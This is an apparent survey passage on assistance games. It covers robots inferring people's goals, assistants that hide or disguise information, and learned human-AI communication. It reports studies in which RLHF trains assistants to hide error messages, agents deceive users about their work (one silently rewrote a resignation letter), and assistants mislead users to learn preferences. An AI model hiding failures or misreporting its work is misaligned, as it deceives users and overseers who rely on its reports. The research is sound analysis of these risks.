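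The robot can also put off choices that it can't undo. Suppose it is cooking alone, prepares one unit per step, and knows that the person will name the meal after the second step. Both recipes need one unit of bread and one of meat, but a second unit of bread would spoil the soup, and any tomatoes would spoil the sandwich. With a discount of 0.9 per step and both meals equally likely, the robot's options are worth:

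| What the robot does before the answer | Average value |
|---|---|
| Commits to a sandwich | 0.36 |
| Does nothing | 0.56 |
| Prepares one bread and one meat | 0.69 |

The last plan finishes each meal as early as if the robot had known from the start which one the person wanted. A fixed-objective robot that was certain the person wanted the sandwich might also prepare bread and then meat, but it would have no reason to prefer that order to preparing both units of bread first, because the order matters only if the robot expects to learn something.

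### Leading people to a telling choice

A robot can create a situation in which a person's next move will reveal their goal, instead of waiting for them to reveal it. Sadigh and colleagues did this with self-driving cars in *Information gathering actions over human internal state* (2016). Their car planned its movements partly to learn about a human driver. A car might, for example, edge towards the next lane to find out whether the driver there is paying attention. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found that, in driving simulations, a car that probed in this way did better overall than one that learned passively.

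Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for what they call critical decision points. These are states where people with different goals would make different next moves. For each possible goal, the robot has a set of policies that a person might follow, and it averages them to predict the next move. It then adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

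M(s, H) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ), summed over all pairs of goals i and j

Here s is the state, H is the history so far, π̄ᵢ is the averaged prediction for goal i, and D measures how far apart two predictions are. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold.

The sandwich and the soup make a small example. Suppose the person reaches at random for any unit the recipe still needs, and D is half the sum of the differences in probability, so that it runs from 0 to 1:

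| Already prepared | Next move for a sandwich | Next move for soup | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bread ⅔, meat ⅓ | Bread ¼, meat ¼, tomatoes ½ | 0.50 |
| Meat | Bread | Bread ⅓, tomatoes ⅔ | 0.67 |
| Bread and meat | Bread | Tomatoes | 1 |

If the two meals are equally likely at first, a robot that sees the person make one move can identify the right meal 75% of the time in the first state, 83% in the second and every time in the third. When the robot prepares what both recipes need, the person's next move reveals which meal they want. This is the same plan that kept the robot's options open in the previous example.

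To reach such states without neglecting the task, the robot plans a few moves ahead, acts and then plans again:

1. It builds a tree of possible futures, alternating its own actions with the person's likely replies.
2. It gives each future a task cost C and a disagreement score M.
3. It picks the future with the lowest λ₁C − λ₂M and takes only the first step towards it. (The paper prints a plus sign before M, but its explanation calls for high disagreement.)
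4. It watches what the person does, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and starts again.

In the cooking experiments, Ghose and colleagues used 30 recipes, many of which shared long sequences of steps. The robot looked four moves ahead and considered the five most likely actions at each move, for up to 625 possible futures. It replaced C with a score for how widely an action is shared among recipes, and M with a measure of how much the future would change its belief. The researchers set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10 by trial. In one case, the robot suspected that the person was making either a parfait or oatmeal, so it fetched a spoon, which both require. The person then had to fetch sugar for the parfait or salt for the oatmeal.

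An efficient team would need 18.7 steps per recipe on average. In simulation, each method added some unnecessary ones:

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Lead the person to critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Maximize information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Lead the person to decision points, ignoring what has happened so far | 9.46 |
| Act on the likeliest goal (Bayesian Delegation) | 11.0 |

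The robot with the full method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. It needed both parts of its score, because when it considered only how widely recipes shared an action, it predicted the goal well but wasted steps. With only the change in belief, it wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly.

These experiments used simulated people, except in the trials on a real robot arm, where one of the researchers played the person and cooked two recipes with each method. The full method added one step for one recipe and three for the other, while the alternatives added between seven and ten. The simulated people always acted, and they never made mistakes or changed their minds. In the kitchen that Malik and colleagues solved, however, the person asked for a sandwich by doing nothing, so a planner that rules out doing nothing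 would miss one of the best signals available. Ghose and colleagues also adapted the rival methods to a task with turns, although Bayesian Delegation was designed for players who act at the same time.

They also tested the method in a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The seeker knew the six to eight routes the hider might follow, but not which one. It showed itself so that the hider fled towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In all four simulated environments, it caught the hider sooner than a seeker that explored at random or one that just closed in. On real robots, with a researcher steering the hider, it needed 27 steps on average, while the other two needed 39 and 24 more.

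### Committing first

A robot shapes a person's choices most completely if it announces its whole policy before they act. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022; first released in 2021) studies a game with many episodes in which the robot never sees the reward. In each episode, the robot commits to a policy, the person sees it and responds, and the robot learns from the response.

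In one of their test environments, a robot and a person move a cart around a seven-by-seven grid. All the doors between cells are locked, but the robot can open two at a time, and the person chooses where to push the cart. Three cells hold rewards worth 1, 2 and 3, and only the person knows where they are. The robot's policy determines which doors will open, so the robot is in effect designing a maze for the person.

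How much the robot learns from a person's move depends on the maze. If a cell has only one exit, the move reveals little about where the rewards are. Suppose instead that a maze offers a choice between a nearby reward of 1 and a larger one further away, and that the episode ends when the person collects either. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the person will walk up to 6 extra steps for a reward of 2 and up to 10 for a reward of 3. By changing the length of the detour between episodes, the robot can find out how much more the larger reward is worth.

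Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the person responds perfectly and the robot can create any environment, there is always a policy for which the person's response identifies the reward function, apart from its scale and a constant. Neither affects what the players should do. But the right environment depends on the reward function, which the robot doesn't know. The robot can use the result to check in a single episode whether a guess is correct, but it has to come up with the guess first. Also, few robots have nearly that much control over their surroundings.

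In each episode of their practical algorithm, the robot picks a reward function at random from those that fit everything the person has done so far, and follows the policy that would be best if it were true. The algorithm doesn't set deliberate tests, but if the guess is wrong in a way that matters, the person's response should eventually contradict it, and the robot then discards it. Assuming this always happens, the average loss shrinks to zero. Reward functions that lead to the same joint behaviour can remain candidates, because the robot doesn't need to tell them apart.

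After a few episodes with simulated people, this robot was losing much less reward than one that learned from a single maze. It kept its advantage when the people made Boltzmann errors and the other robot could watch them repeatedly in the same maze. The robot learned more from a response in a new environment than from another response in an old one. Planning is harder with error-prone people, though, because there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point.

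### When prompting becomes unwelcome influence

In an assistance game, any trouble a prompt causes the person also lowers the robot's reward, so the robot prompts only if it expects the person to be better off. This protection weakens when designers reward the robot for gaining information itself, as Ghose and colleagues do with the weight λ₂. If λ₂ is high enough, the robot will make the meal worse to learn which meal it is.

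In the kitchen method, the robot keeps its own options open by preparing the ingredients that many recipes share, but this also leaves the person with fewer general actions. Ghose and colleagues intend this, since the person then has to take a specific action. But someone who hasn't decided between a parfait and oatmeal would also like to start with a shared item, such as the spoon. The robot makes them decide early, then treats the hurried choice as evidence of a goal they had all along. The model can't represent this problem because it assumes that the person's goal is fixed from the start.

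Prompts can also distort the evidence a robot gathers about people. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) argues that automated vehicles help shape the behaviour they observe when they clarify requests, explain manoeuvres and prepare drivers to take over. Methods for judging a driver's attention or trust depend on how the vehicle obtained its observations, so they may not carry over to such vehicles. Feng proposes judging these systems by whether drivers understand what is happening, rely on the vehicle appropriately, and can still do what is required of them in time.

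In traffic, the person a robot prompts is often not the person it serves. Suppose that by edging towards another lane, a car can learn something worth 2 to its passenger, but would scare the driver there, a harm of 5. The car will do it if its reward covers only the passenger. The hide-and-seek robot uses the person's reactions to defeat them. Its objective, to catch the hider, is fixed and certain, and the robot is unsure only of the hider's route. A robot can therefore benefit from provoking a revealing reaction even when it is certain of its objective and working against the person.

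A robot that only makes proposals and waits for permission can still influence people through what it proposes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* compares a robot that proposes the most valuable improvement with one that proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. The paper calls the second strategy "corporate" because it leads to many exchanges, which are profitable for companies that charge by use. If a rational person would accept either of two improvements, one worth 1 and the other worth 10, the corporate robot has no reason to prefer the better one. It could offer the smaller improvement first and the larger one later.

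## Filtering a software list: signalling by hiding information

A user wants to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and types a command to list its versions. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the computer. The list will show which versions are available but not which are compatible. The user's assistant knows only which are compatible. It can't send the user a message and can only remove versions from the list before the user sees it.

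Emmons and colleagues use this example to study partially observable assistance games, in which the person and the assistant share a reward but each may see only part of the world. The pair scores 1 if the user installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise. The assistant's best policy is to hide every incompatible version. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds one time in three, but one who picks from the filtered list always succeeds.

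The user doesn't need to know about the filter. They can take the list as a plain record of what is available and pick anything on it. Emmons and colleagues call this observing naively. The signal therefore works without a convention, unlike a coloured button.

The assistant in this example is certain of the objective, so a fixed-objective assistant would filter the list in the same way. This certainty does harm only if the assistant is wrong. Suppose a stable version and an experimental one are both compatible, and the assistant is certain that the user wants the stable one. It then expects to lose nothing by hiding the experimental version too. A user who wants the experimental version never sees it, so they can't make the choice that would have revealed the mistake. An assistant with some doubt has a reason to leave both on the list.

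### One action and a whole policy

Hiding versions withholds information in one sense and provides it in another. To separate the two, Emmons and colleagues use a standard comparison, in which one signal is less informative than another if someone who had the second could produce the first from it, possibly by adding randomness, without knowing anything else about the world. An action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the user a more informative signal.

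If the assistant hides versions 3 and 7, anyone with the full list can cross them out to get the shorter one, but the shorter list doesn't show whether 3 and 7 were available. Hiding them is therefore interference. The assistant has 1,024 possible actions, one for each set of versions it could hide, and all of them except hiding nothing are interference.

Under its best policy, the assistant chooses which versions to hide based on which ones are compatible. Someone with only the full list can't produce the filtered list, because they don't know which versions to cross out. The filtered list therefore contains information about compatibility that the full list lacks. A policy interferes only if another policy with the same effects would have given the user a more informative signal, and showing everything is not such a policy.

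The filter keeps the user from learning which incompatible versions are available. This doesn't affect the reward in the game, but it would matter to someone who also needed a version for a second computer.

The definition for policies also counts inaction as interference. A robot interferes if it passes up any harmless chance to show what it knows, such as visibly trying the handle of a door it knows is locked.

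Both definitions ignore what the user already knows. Hiding the computer's Linux version from someone who saw it a minute ago can count as interference. Showing them the version again instead of something new may not count as interference if the assistant cannot show both. Emmons and colleagues consider these flaws minor because none of their examples depend on them.

### When hiding is unnecessary

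For one person deciding alone, extra information never lowers the best achievable result, because the person can ignore it. The software list seems to break this rule, since the pair does worse with the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove three theorems about when it still holds:

- If the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions.
- If the assistant can send the user unlimited messages for free, some optimal pair again involves no interfering actions.
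- In every partially observable assistance game, some optimal pair involves no interference at the level of the policy.

In the first two cases, the user can also take everything at face value.

The argument starts with an optimal pair in which the assistant hides something. Have the assistant show it instead, and have the user discard the surplus by crossing out whatever the assistant would have hidden. The user then acts exactly as before, so the new pair earns the same reward. (If the assistant's action had garbled the information at random, the user has to roll the dice instead and remember the results.)

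This works only if the user can tell what the assistant would have hidden, which they can when the assistant knows nothing that they don't. With the software list, the user doesn't know which versions are incompatible, so they can't tell what would have been hidden. A free channel solves the problem because the assistant can use it to report everything it has observed.

The theorem about policies needs another step, because there might be an endless series of policies, each more informative than the last. At each point in the game, Emmons and colleagues pick the optimal policy that leaves the user least uncertain about the world. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a belief is spread over the possibilities. They show that no policy with the same effects is more informative than this one.

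Such a policy can still overwrite everything the user would have seen. For example, suppose a thermometer shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The assistant has better evidence about the temperature and replaces the number with its own estimate. Each replacement is an interfering action because it destroys the original reading, but the user ends up knowing more. The assistant could also write its estimate in code and still satisfy the theorem, as long as the user knew the code.

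In another example, the assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average payoff is 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, even though it gets no separate reward for honesty.

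*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a similar assistant can learn the opposite from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The assistant can send error messages where the evaluator won't see them. When the log doesn't mention an installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed attempt or never tried. If they think hiding is unlikely enough, they rate this log above one with an error message, and the assistant learns to hide its errors. With an evaluator who is too suspicious of missing entries, the assistant instead learns to produce long logs that nobody wants.

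The assistant in the assistance game maximizes the true reward, while the RLHF assistant maximizes whatever looks good to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues point out that the two goals would coincide if the evaluator knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, which they call unrealistic. They also tried a version of RLHF that accounts for what the evaluator can't see. It found the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the true reward. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, treats RLHF's failure, observation interference and the changed off-switch game as consequences of neither side seeing everything.

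### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

All three theorems allow the user to follow whatever policy works best, however odd. In a second example from Emmons and colleagues, the user behaves more naturally, which gives the assistant a reason to mislead them.

The user has to choose one of two computers in a cluster for a job. Both use ordinary processors (CPUs), one from Intel and the other from AMD. The user has a weak preference between the brands, worth 1, and a strong preference, worth 10, about whether a later job runs on a CPU machine or one built around graphics chips (GPUs). The assistant must schedule that later job without knowing which type the user prefers. But it can make one of the two computers look like a GPU machine and see which one the user picks.

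Suppose the two possible answers to each question are equally likely. If the assistant shows the computers as they are, the user gets the brand they prefer, but the assistant has to guess about the later job, for an average of 1 + 5 = 6. If it disguises one of them, the user's choice reveals the stronger preference. The user then gets their preferred brand only half the time, but the assistant schedules the later job correctly, for an average of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

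A user and an honest assistant could do equally well if the user picked the first computer to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU", whatever their brands. But the two would have to agree on this code in advance, and the user would have to ignore their own preference between the computers. Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible. They say a user acts naively if they won't give up immediate reward to send a signal, and they prove that in some games, no optimal pair has both a user who acts naively and an assistant that doesn't interfere. The disguise counts as interference even at the level of the policy, because it gives the user less information about the computers and no other information in return.

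Filtering the software list is the only example that depends on uncertainty about the objective, and it comes closest to a lie. An assistant with a fixed objective would have no preference to discover, so it would leave the display unchanged.

The assistant could instead ask for the user's preference. The user would then get the right brand now and the right machine later, for a total of 11. Emmons and colleagues prove that when communication is free in both directions, some optimal pair of strategies has the user take everything at face value and the assistant never interfere. They add that asking before every decision would be cumbersome. But here one answer would settle the later decisions as well as one disguised choice does, so asking is better if its penalty is below 0.5.

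### Simplifying a choice for a user who makes mistakes

The third motive for hiding information is that people make errors. A user has to pick one of two flags, which are settings that change what a command does. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the user the full manual, which reveals how much each flag is worth, or a short summary, which reveals only which is better.

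The user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. After reading the manual, they pick the wrong flag 27% of the time when the better one is worth 1 and 0.1% of the time when it is worth 7, so they get 3.86 on average. After reading the summary, they expect the better flag to be worth 4 and pick the wrong one 1.8% of the time, so they get 3.93 on average. The assistant should therefore hide the manual. Neither player has private information here, but the theorem that rules out a need to interfere in such cases doesn't apply, because it assumes the user makes no mistakes.

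In the calculation, the manual does worse than the summary because it reveals when little is at stake, and the user is then careless. The manual's length plays no part, although Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread. If paying attention takes effort, a user who knows that a choice hardly matters may be right to be careless, but the summary makes them attend to trivial decisions too.

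The benefit is also small, at 0.07 when β = 1 and below 0.09 at every β. The manual is better when β is below about 0.77. At β = 0.5, it averages 3.71 and the summary 3.52, because such an unreliable user needs to know when 7 is at stake. Emmons and colleagues show that, in general, fuller information is at least as good for a sufficiently unreliable user, while for a sufficiently reliable one, hiding how much is at stake is better, provided that the best option stays the same.

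A simulation with five products combines errors and private information. Each product has two attributes, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The user can see only the first attribute and picks a product using the Boltzmann formula. The assistant can see the second attribute of some products, and it hides a fixed number of products from the user. Its best method is to hide the products with the lowest second attribute, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

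Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average reward in each setting. When the assistant had two private observations and the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for the user. With a more reliable user, hiding too many products lowered the reward, because it removed some that only the user could see were good. An assistant with no private observations did best to hide nothing, as the first theorem suggests, and each further private observation strengthened the case for hiding.

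The rules are simple enough to give exact averages for the two extremes, a user who picks at random and one who always picks the highest attribute they can see:

| Products hidden | Random user, assistant sees 2 | Reliable user, assistant sees 0 | Reliable user, assistant sees 2 | Reliable user, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
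| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Hiding products is a crude way for the assistant to pass on what it knows. If an assistant that saw all five attributes could tell the reliable user what they were, the average would be 1.48. Hiding two or three products achieves a little over half of that improvement.

### Messages that take effort or go unread

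The theorem about free messages is reassuring only if messages are free and the user understands them. Emmons and colleagues doubt both conditions, because reading takes time and they expect people and assistants to sometimes misunderstand each other. They therefore think interference will matter even for assistants that can send text.

The theorem can fail if reading a message lowers the user's payoff even slightly. In the software list, filtering alone already earns the maximum of 1, so with a penalty of just 0.01 for reading a message, the pair does best with a filter that sends no messages.

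Things other than a penalty can also prevent communication. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) gives an example in which a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. To the operator, this is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken. The operator can't see this and puts the chance at 30%, so they expect the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

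The robot can ask before acting, for a penalty of 100. If the operator treats the question as routine, they will approve the grab anyway, so the robot saves the 100 by not asking and most likely brings down the stack. If both understand that the robot asks only when something is wrong, the operator stops it. The robot puts the chance that this operator minds the risk at one half. Even so, asking whenever the bracket is broken raises the average reward by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96, and it would be worthwhile for any chance above 12%. The obstacle is therefore that the operator doesn't take the question as a warning, rather than the penalty for asking.

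Tong shows two ways this can improve over repeated rounds. The operator may see enough accidents to become suspicious, or the robot can accept a loss by asking a question that the operator ignores this time but takes into account next time. The learning algorithms from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't cover this problem, because in their games only the person has private information.

Computational difficulty is another reason to favour open channels. Finding the best pair of policies in a partially observable assistance game is NEXP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can exist for the general problem. If the two players share everything they observe, the problem reduces to the single-agent planning used for the cooking games, which is probably easier.

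The theorems also assume that nobody else is listening. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe two rivals who each search one of two places for treasure and split it if they search the same place. With no information, each gets half on average. If an AI system tells only one of them where the treasure is, that player gets three quarters. If both hear the advice, each gets half again. Mattsson and colleagues also find games in which public advice helps the user without helping the opponent only if the AI system reveals part, but not all, of what it knows. When an opponent is listening, an assistant can therefore have good reason to withhold information, even if sending messages takes no effort and everyone understands them.

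### Telling a helpful filter from a deceptive one

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. Things that such a user considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Hidden information makes them less certain but doesn't mislead them. If they know that the assistant removes incompatible versions, they won't conclude that a missing version is unavailable.

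That defence doesn't cover users who take the list at face value. They install a compatible version but also come to believe that the hidden versions are unavailable, which may be false. The filter is easy to use because nobody has to know about it, but for the same reason it can't guarantee that users' beliefs are calibrated.

Recent work on auditing AI systems defines deception and misleading omission broadly enough to include some helpful filters. *Trilemma* (2026) defines deception as systematically trying to make someone believe something false. The definition doesn't depend on intent, and it covers misleading someone with only true statements. *ASSERT* (2026) defines a misleading omission as a selectively incomplete response that creates a false impression that matters. By this definition, the filtered list doesn't mislead someone installing CUDA on this computer, but it could mislead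 someone who asked what was available for another computer.

Emmons and colleagues show that a user who isn't sure of the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs by assigning a calibrated probability to each possible policy. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant hides incompatible versions and a 10% chance that it hides versions for some unrelated reason, in which case a third of those it shows are compatible. The user should expect a listed version to work 93% of the time. Their confidence that the assistant hides incompatible versions should rise from 90% to 96% if they try one listed version and it works, or drop to zero if it doesn't.

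This test can't expose an assistant that hides incompatible versions but also hides good ones made by a sponsor's competitors. Everything on its list works, so the user's trust keeps growing. The user would have to see what the assistant hid to find the problem.

The benefit of a filter also depends on whose interests it serves. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a user who has to guess a string of ones and zeros and an AI system that knows the string but wants the user to guess "one" as often as possible. Even if the system chooses the scheme that helps the user most from among the signalling schemes that are best for itself, the user scores at most 1.5 times what they would with no signal. When every digit is a coin toss, full disclosure could as much as double the no-signal score. Consulting a second adviser doesn't necessarily make up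 for the missing information. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives an example in which the advisers are a prosecutor and a defence attorney. The prosecutor reveals nothing because the user already leans towards conviction, and the two advisers together still don't reveal enough for the user to make the best decision.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often current AI agents mislead users about their own work. Nine models carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as broken files or orders that conflicted with the user's request. A language model then compared what each agent told the user with a record of what it had seen and done. It judged between 0% (Claude Opus 5) and 25% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of each model's runs deceptive. Most of these cases were plainly false statements. About one in six was concealment, in which the agent's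 report appeared complete but left out an important fact the agent knew. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that a resignation letter it was supposed to send was empty, wrote new text and attached the altered file, but didn't mention the change when it wrote to the user.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could show when they are interfering and let users override the interference. The software list could end with a line such as "four versions hidden as incompatible" and a button to show them. The user would keep the benefit of the filter and could still find a version for another computer. If the button showed everything, they could also check whether the assistant had hidden a version that would have worked.

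## Minecraft houses and language models: communication that is learned

In most of the games so far, researchers either computed the best policies or wrote the signalling into the robot. If a shared reward gives both sides a reason to communicate, agents that learn by trial and error to earn that reward should start communicating without anyone telling them to.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) tested this in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* with two artificial agents, an assistant and a principal that stands in for the person. The agents move around a five-by-five grid for ten steps and pick up objects of two kinds. The pair gains 1 point for each object of the target kind and loses 1 for each of the other kind. Only the principal knows which kind is the target, and the agents can't send messages.

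The researchers trained both agents together by Q-learning, in which each agent's neural network learns to estimate the total reward that a move will lead to. The target changed from task to task, and the networks learned only between tasks, so during a task the assistant had to work out the target by watching. On new tasks, the pairs scored:

| | Principal alone | With the assistant | With an assistant that knows the target |
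|---|---|---|---|
| Moving is free | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Each move by the principal loses 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

When moving carried a penalty, the principal did little more than show the assistant the target, and the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. Sometimes the principal stayed still and the assistant inferred the target from that, as the kitchen robot learns from a person who waits. The pair scored only 2.0 when the assistant had no memory of earlier steps.

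In another experiment, each agent could see only the cells next to it. The assistant learned to follow the principal until it saw a move that revealed the target, and then go off to collect objects by itself.

Questions and answers emerged when the researchers let the assistant see the target in half of the tasks. The principal didn't know whether the assistant had seen it, and the principal's moves carried a small penalty, so it no longer volunteered the information. An assistant that hadn't seen the target signalled this by moving into the principal's view. The principal then walked until it saw the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should pick it up.

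Ten people then took the principal's place in a version with lemons and plums. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the assistant and its artificial partner averaged 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Excluding those games, people did as well as the artificial partner, so the assistant had trouble understanding people rather than working alongside them.

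Woodward and colleagues blame habits that the two agents had picked up from each other. In the experiment with limited vision, for example, both agents tended to set off in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. The researchers suggest training each assistant with many partners. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms let the assistant use any standard "no-regret" learning method, but the algorithms also prescribe how the person should learn.

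### Building a house without seeing the plan

The grid has only two possible objectives, and earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. *AssistanceZero* uses a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. Each objective is a house, which the person sees as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees only the blocks already in place and what the person does. The building site measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Placing or breaking a block earns a reward of 1 if it brings the site closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes the site further from it.

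The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see. When the house was hidden, most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero, the researchers' own algorithm, separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Its neural network remembers the game so far and has four outputs:

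- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- the actions the assistant should consider
- the reward it can expect from here on

The first output is the assistant's belief about the objective, given separately for each position. This is enough to estimate the value of a move because the reward is a sum over blocks.

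To choose a move, the assistant simulates possible futures. It tries a promising action, samples a likely action for the person, works out where the blocks would be and averages the reward over the possible houses. It then predicts the house again based on the simulated person's action, and continues from there. In training, it runs 100 of these simulations for each move. Because the assistant updates its prediction during the search, a plan can score higher because of what the person's next actions would reveal about the house, so the designers don't have to add a separate reward for gathering information.

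The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated person on 1,000 houses that neither had seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with extra training aids | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

One training aid rewarded PPO only for the blocks it placed. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might keep the person from building in order to place the blocks itself. AssistanceZero did just as well when they switched off its search after training, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during the game. It did need memory, as the assistant on the grid did. Without memory, its net contribution to the house was about zero.

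### The simulated builders

An assistant trained with a poor model of people may not help real ones, so the researchers compared eight models. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. Three of the models show the main trade-off:

| Builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
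| Trained only to earn reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Trained to imitate people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The builder trained only on reward was far too efficient to resemble a person. The pure imitator predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The researchers therefore trained the final assistant with the imitator that plans ahead.

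The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that copy how companies train language models. The first learned to predict what a builder would do next, like software that autocompletes code. The second was a copy of the first, fine-tuned on the recordings of the human assistant. A simulated person needed 245 actions when working alone, 240 with the autocomplete assistant, 241 with the fine-tuned one, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The comparison leaves out RLHF, which the researchers considered hard to apply here because most moves, such as a step to the left, are hard to judge in isolation.

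Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

### Did anyone teach the assistant?

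The clearest case of communication in the building game is a correction, made after the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one block, the assistant worked out the right height and broke the other extra blocks itself. The person's action had changed its belief about blocks they hadn't touched. Participants said this impressed them. The assistant also dug out a foundation after watching a person outline it. But some of its help required very little information about the house, so it saved effort without any communication.

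None of this shows that people were teaching, because breaking a wrong block earns a point anyway, so a literal person would do it too. *AssistanceZero* lists "understanding pragmatic communication" among the assistant's behaviours, but a literal robot could draw the same conclusion from a broken block. A better test would check whether people break the most informative block first, even when another is closer.

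The simulated builders had little reason to teach, because they planned as if the assistant would do nothing. Any teaching in their behaviour must have come from the recordings. There is a slight hint that people do act differently with a helper. A model trained on people building with an assistant predicted such sessions with an error of 2.06, compared with 2.15 for a model trained on people building alone. This difference could just as well come from how people divided the work with the assistant as from teaching.

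The assistant couldn't ask questions in words. It could have asked by placing a block it was unsure about and seeing if the person removed it, but the researchers didn't test whether it ever did this on purpose. The building game gives good evidence that an assistant can learn to interpret people's actions in a large, realistic task, but much weaker evidence for the other half of the theory, that people choose actions to inform the assistant.

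### Teachers and learners that check themselves

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained artificial teachers as well as learners. Simulated robot arms arrange three coloured blocks to reach one of 35 possible goals. Suppose red and green are close together, blue is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. A naive teacher may move blue to green, but this also puts blue near red, so the learner can't tell which neighbour matters. A pedagogic teacher moves green to blue, away from red.

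The learner infers the goal by Bayes' rule, using its own policy as its model of the teacher. For each possible goal, it multiplies the probabilities that it would have taken each of the teacher's steps itself. Whenever the pedagogic teacher reaches a goal in training, it uses the same rule to try to infer the goal from its own movements, and it earns an extra point if it succeeds. When two goals could be confused, the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogic teacher's.

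What the researchers call a pragmatic learner earns the same extra point for recognizing its own goals. This gives it more distinctive ways of reaching each goal, which makes its policy a better guide to what others are doing. The results for the four pairs were:

| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations | Goals reached, 100 demonstrations | Goals inferred, 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
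| Naive | Literal | 31% | 50% | 75% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 50% | 63% | 80% |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 76% |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 85% |

The demonstration counts are per goal, so even the smaller one comes to 3,500 in all. With that many demonstrations, pragmatic learning helped more than pedagogic teaching. With ten times as many, pragmatic learning added almost nothing when the teacher was naive, but pedagogic teaching still helped.

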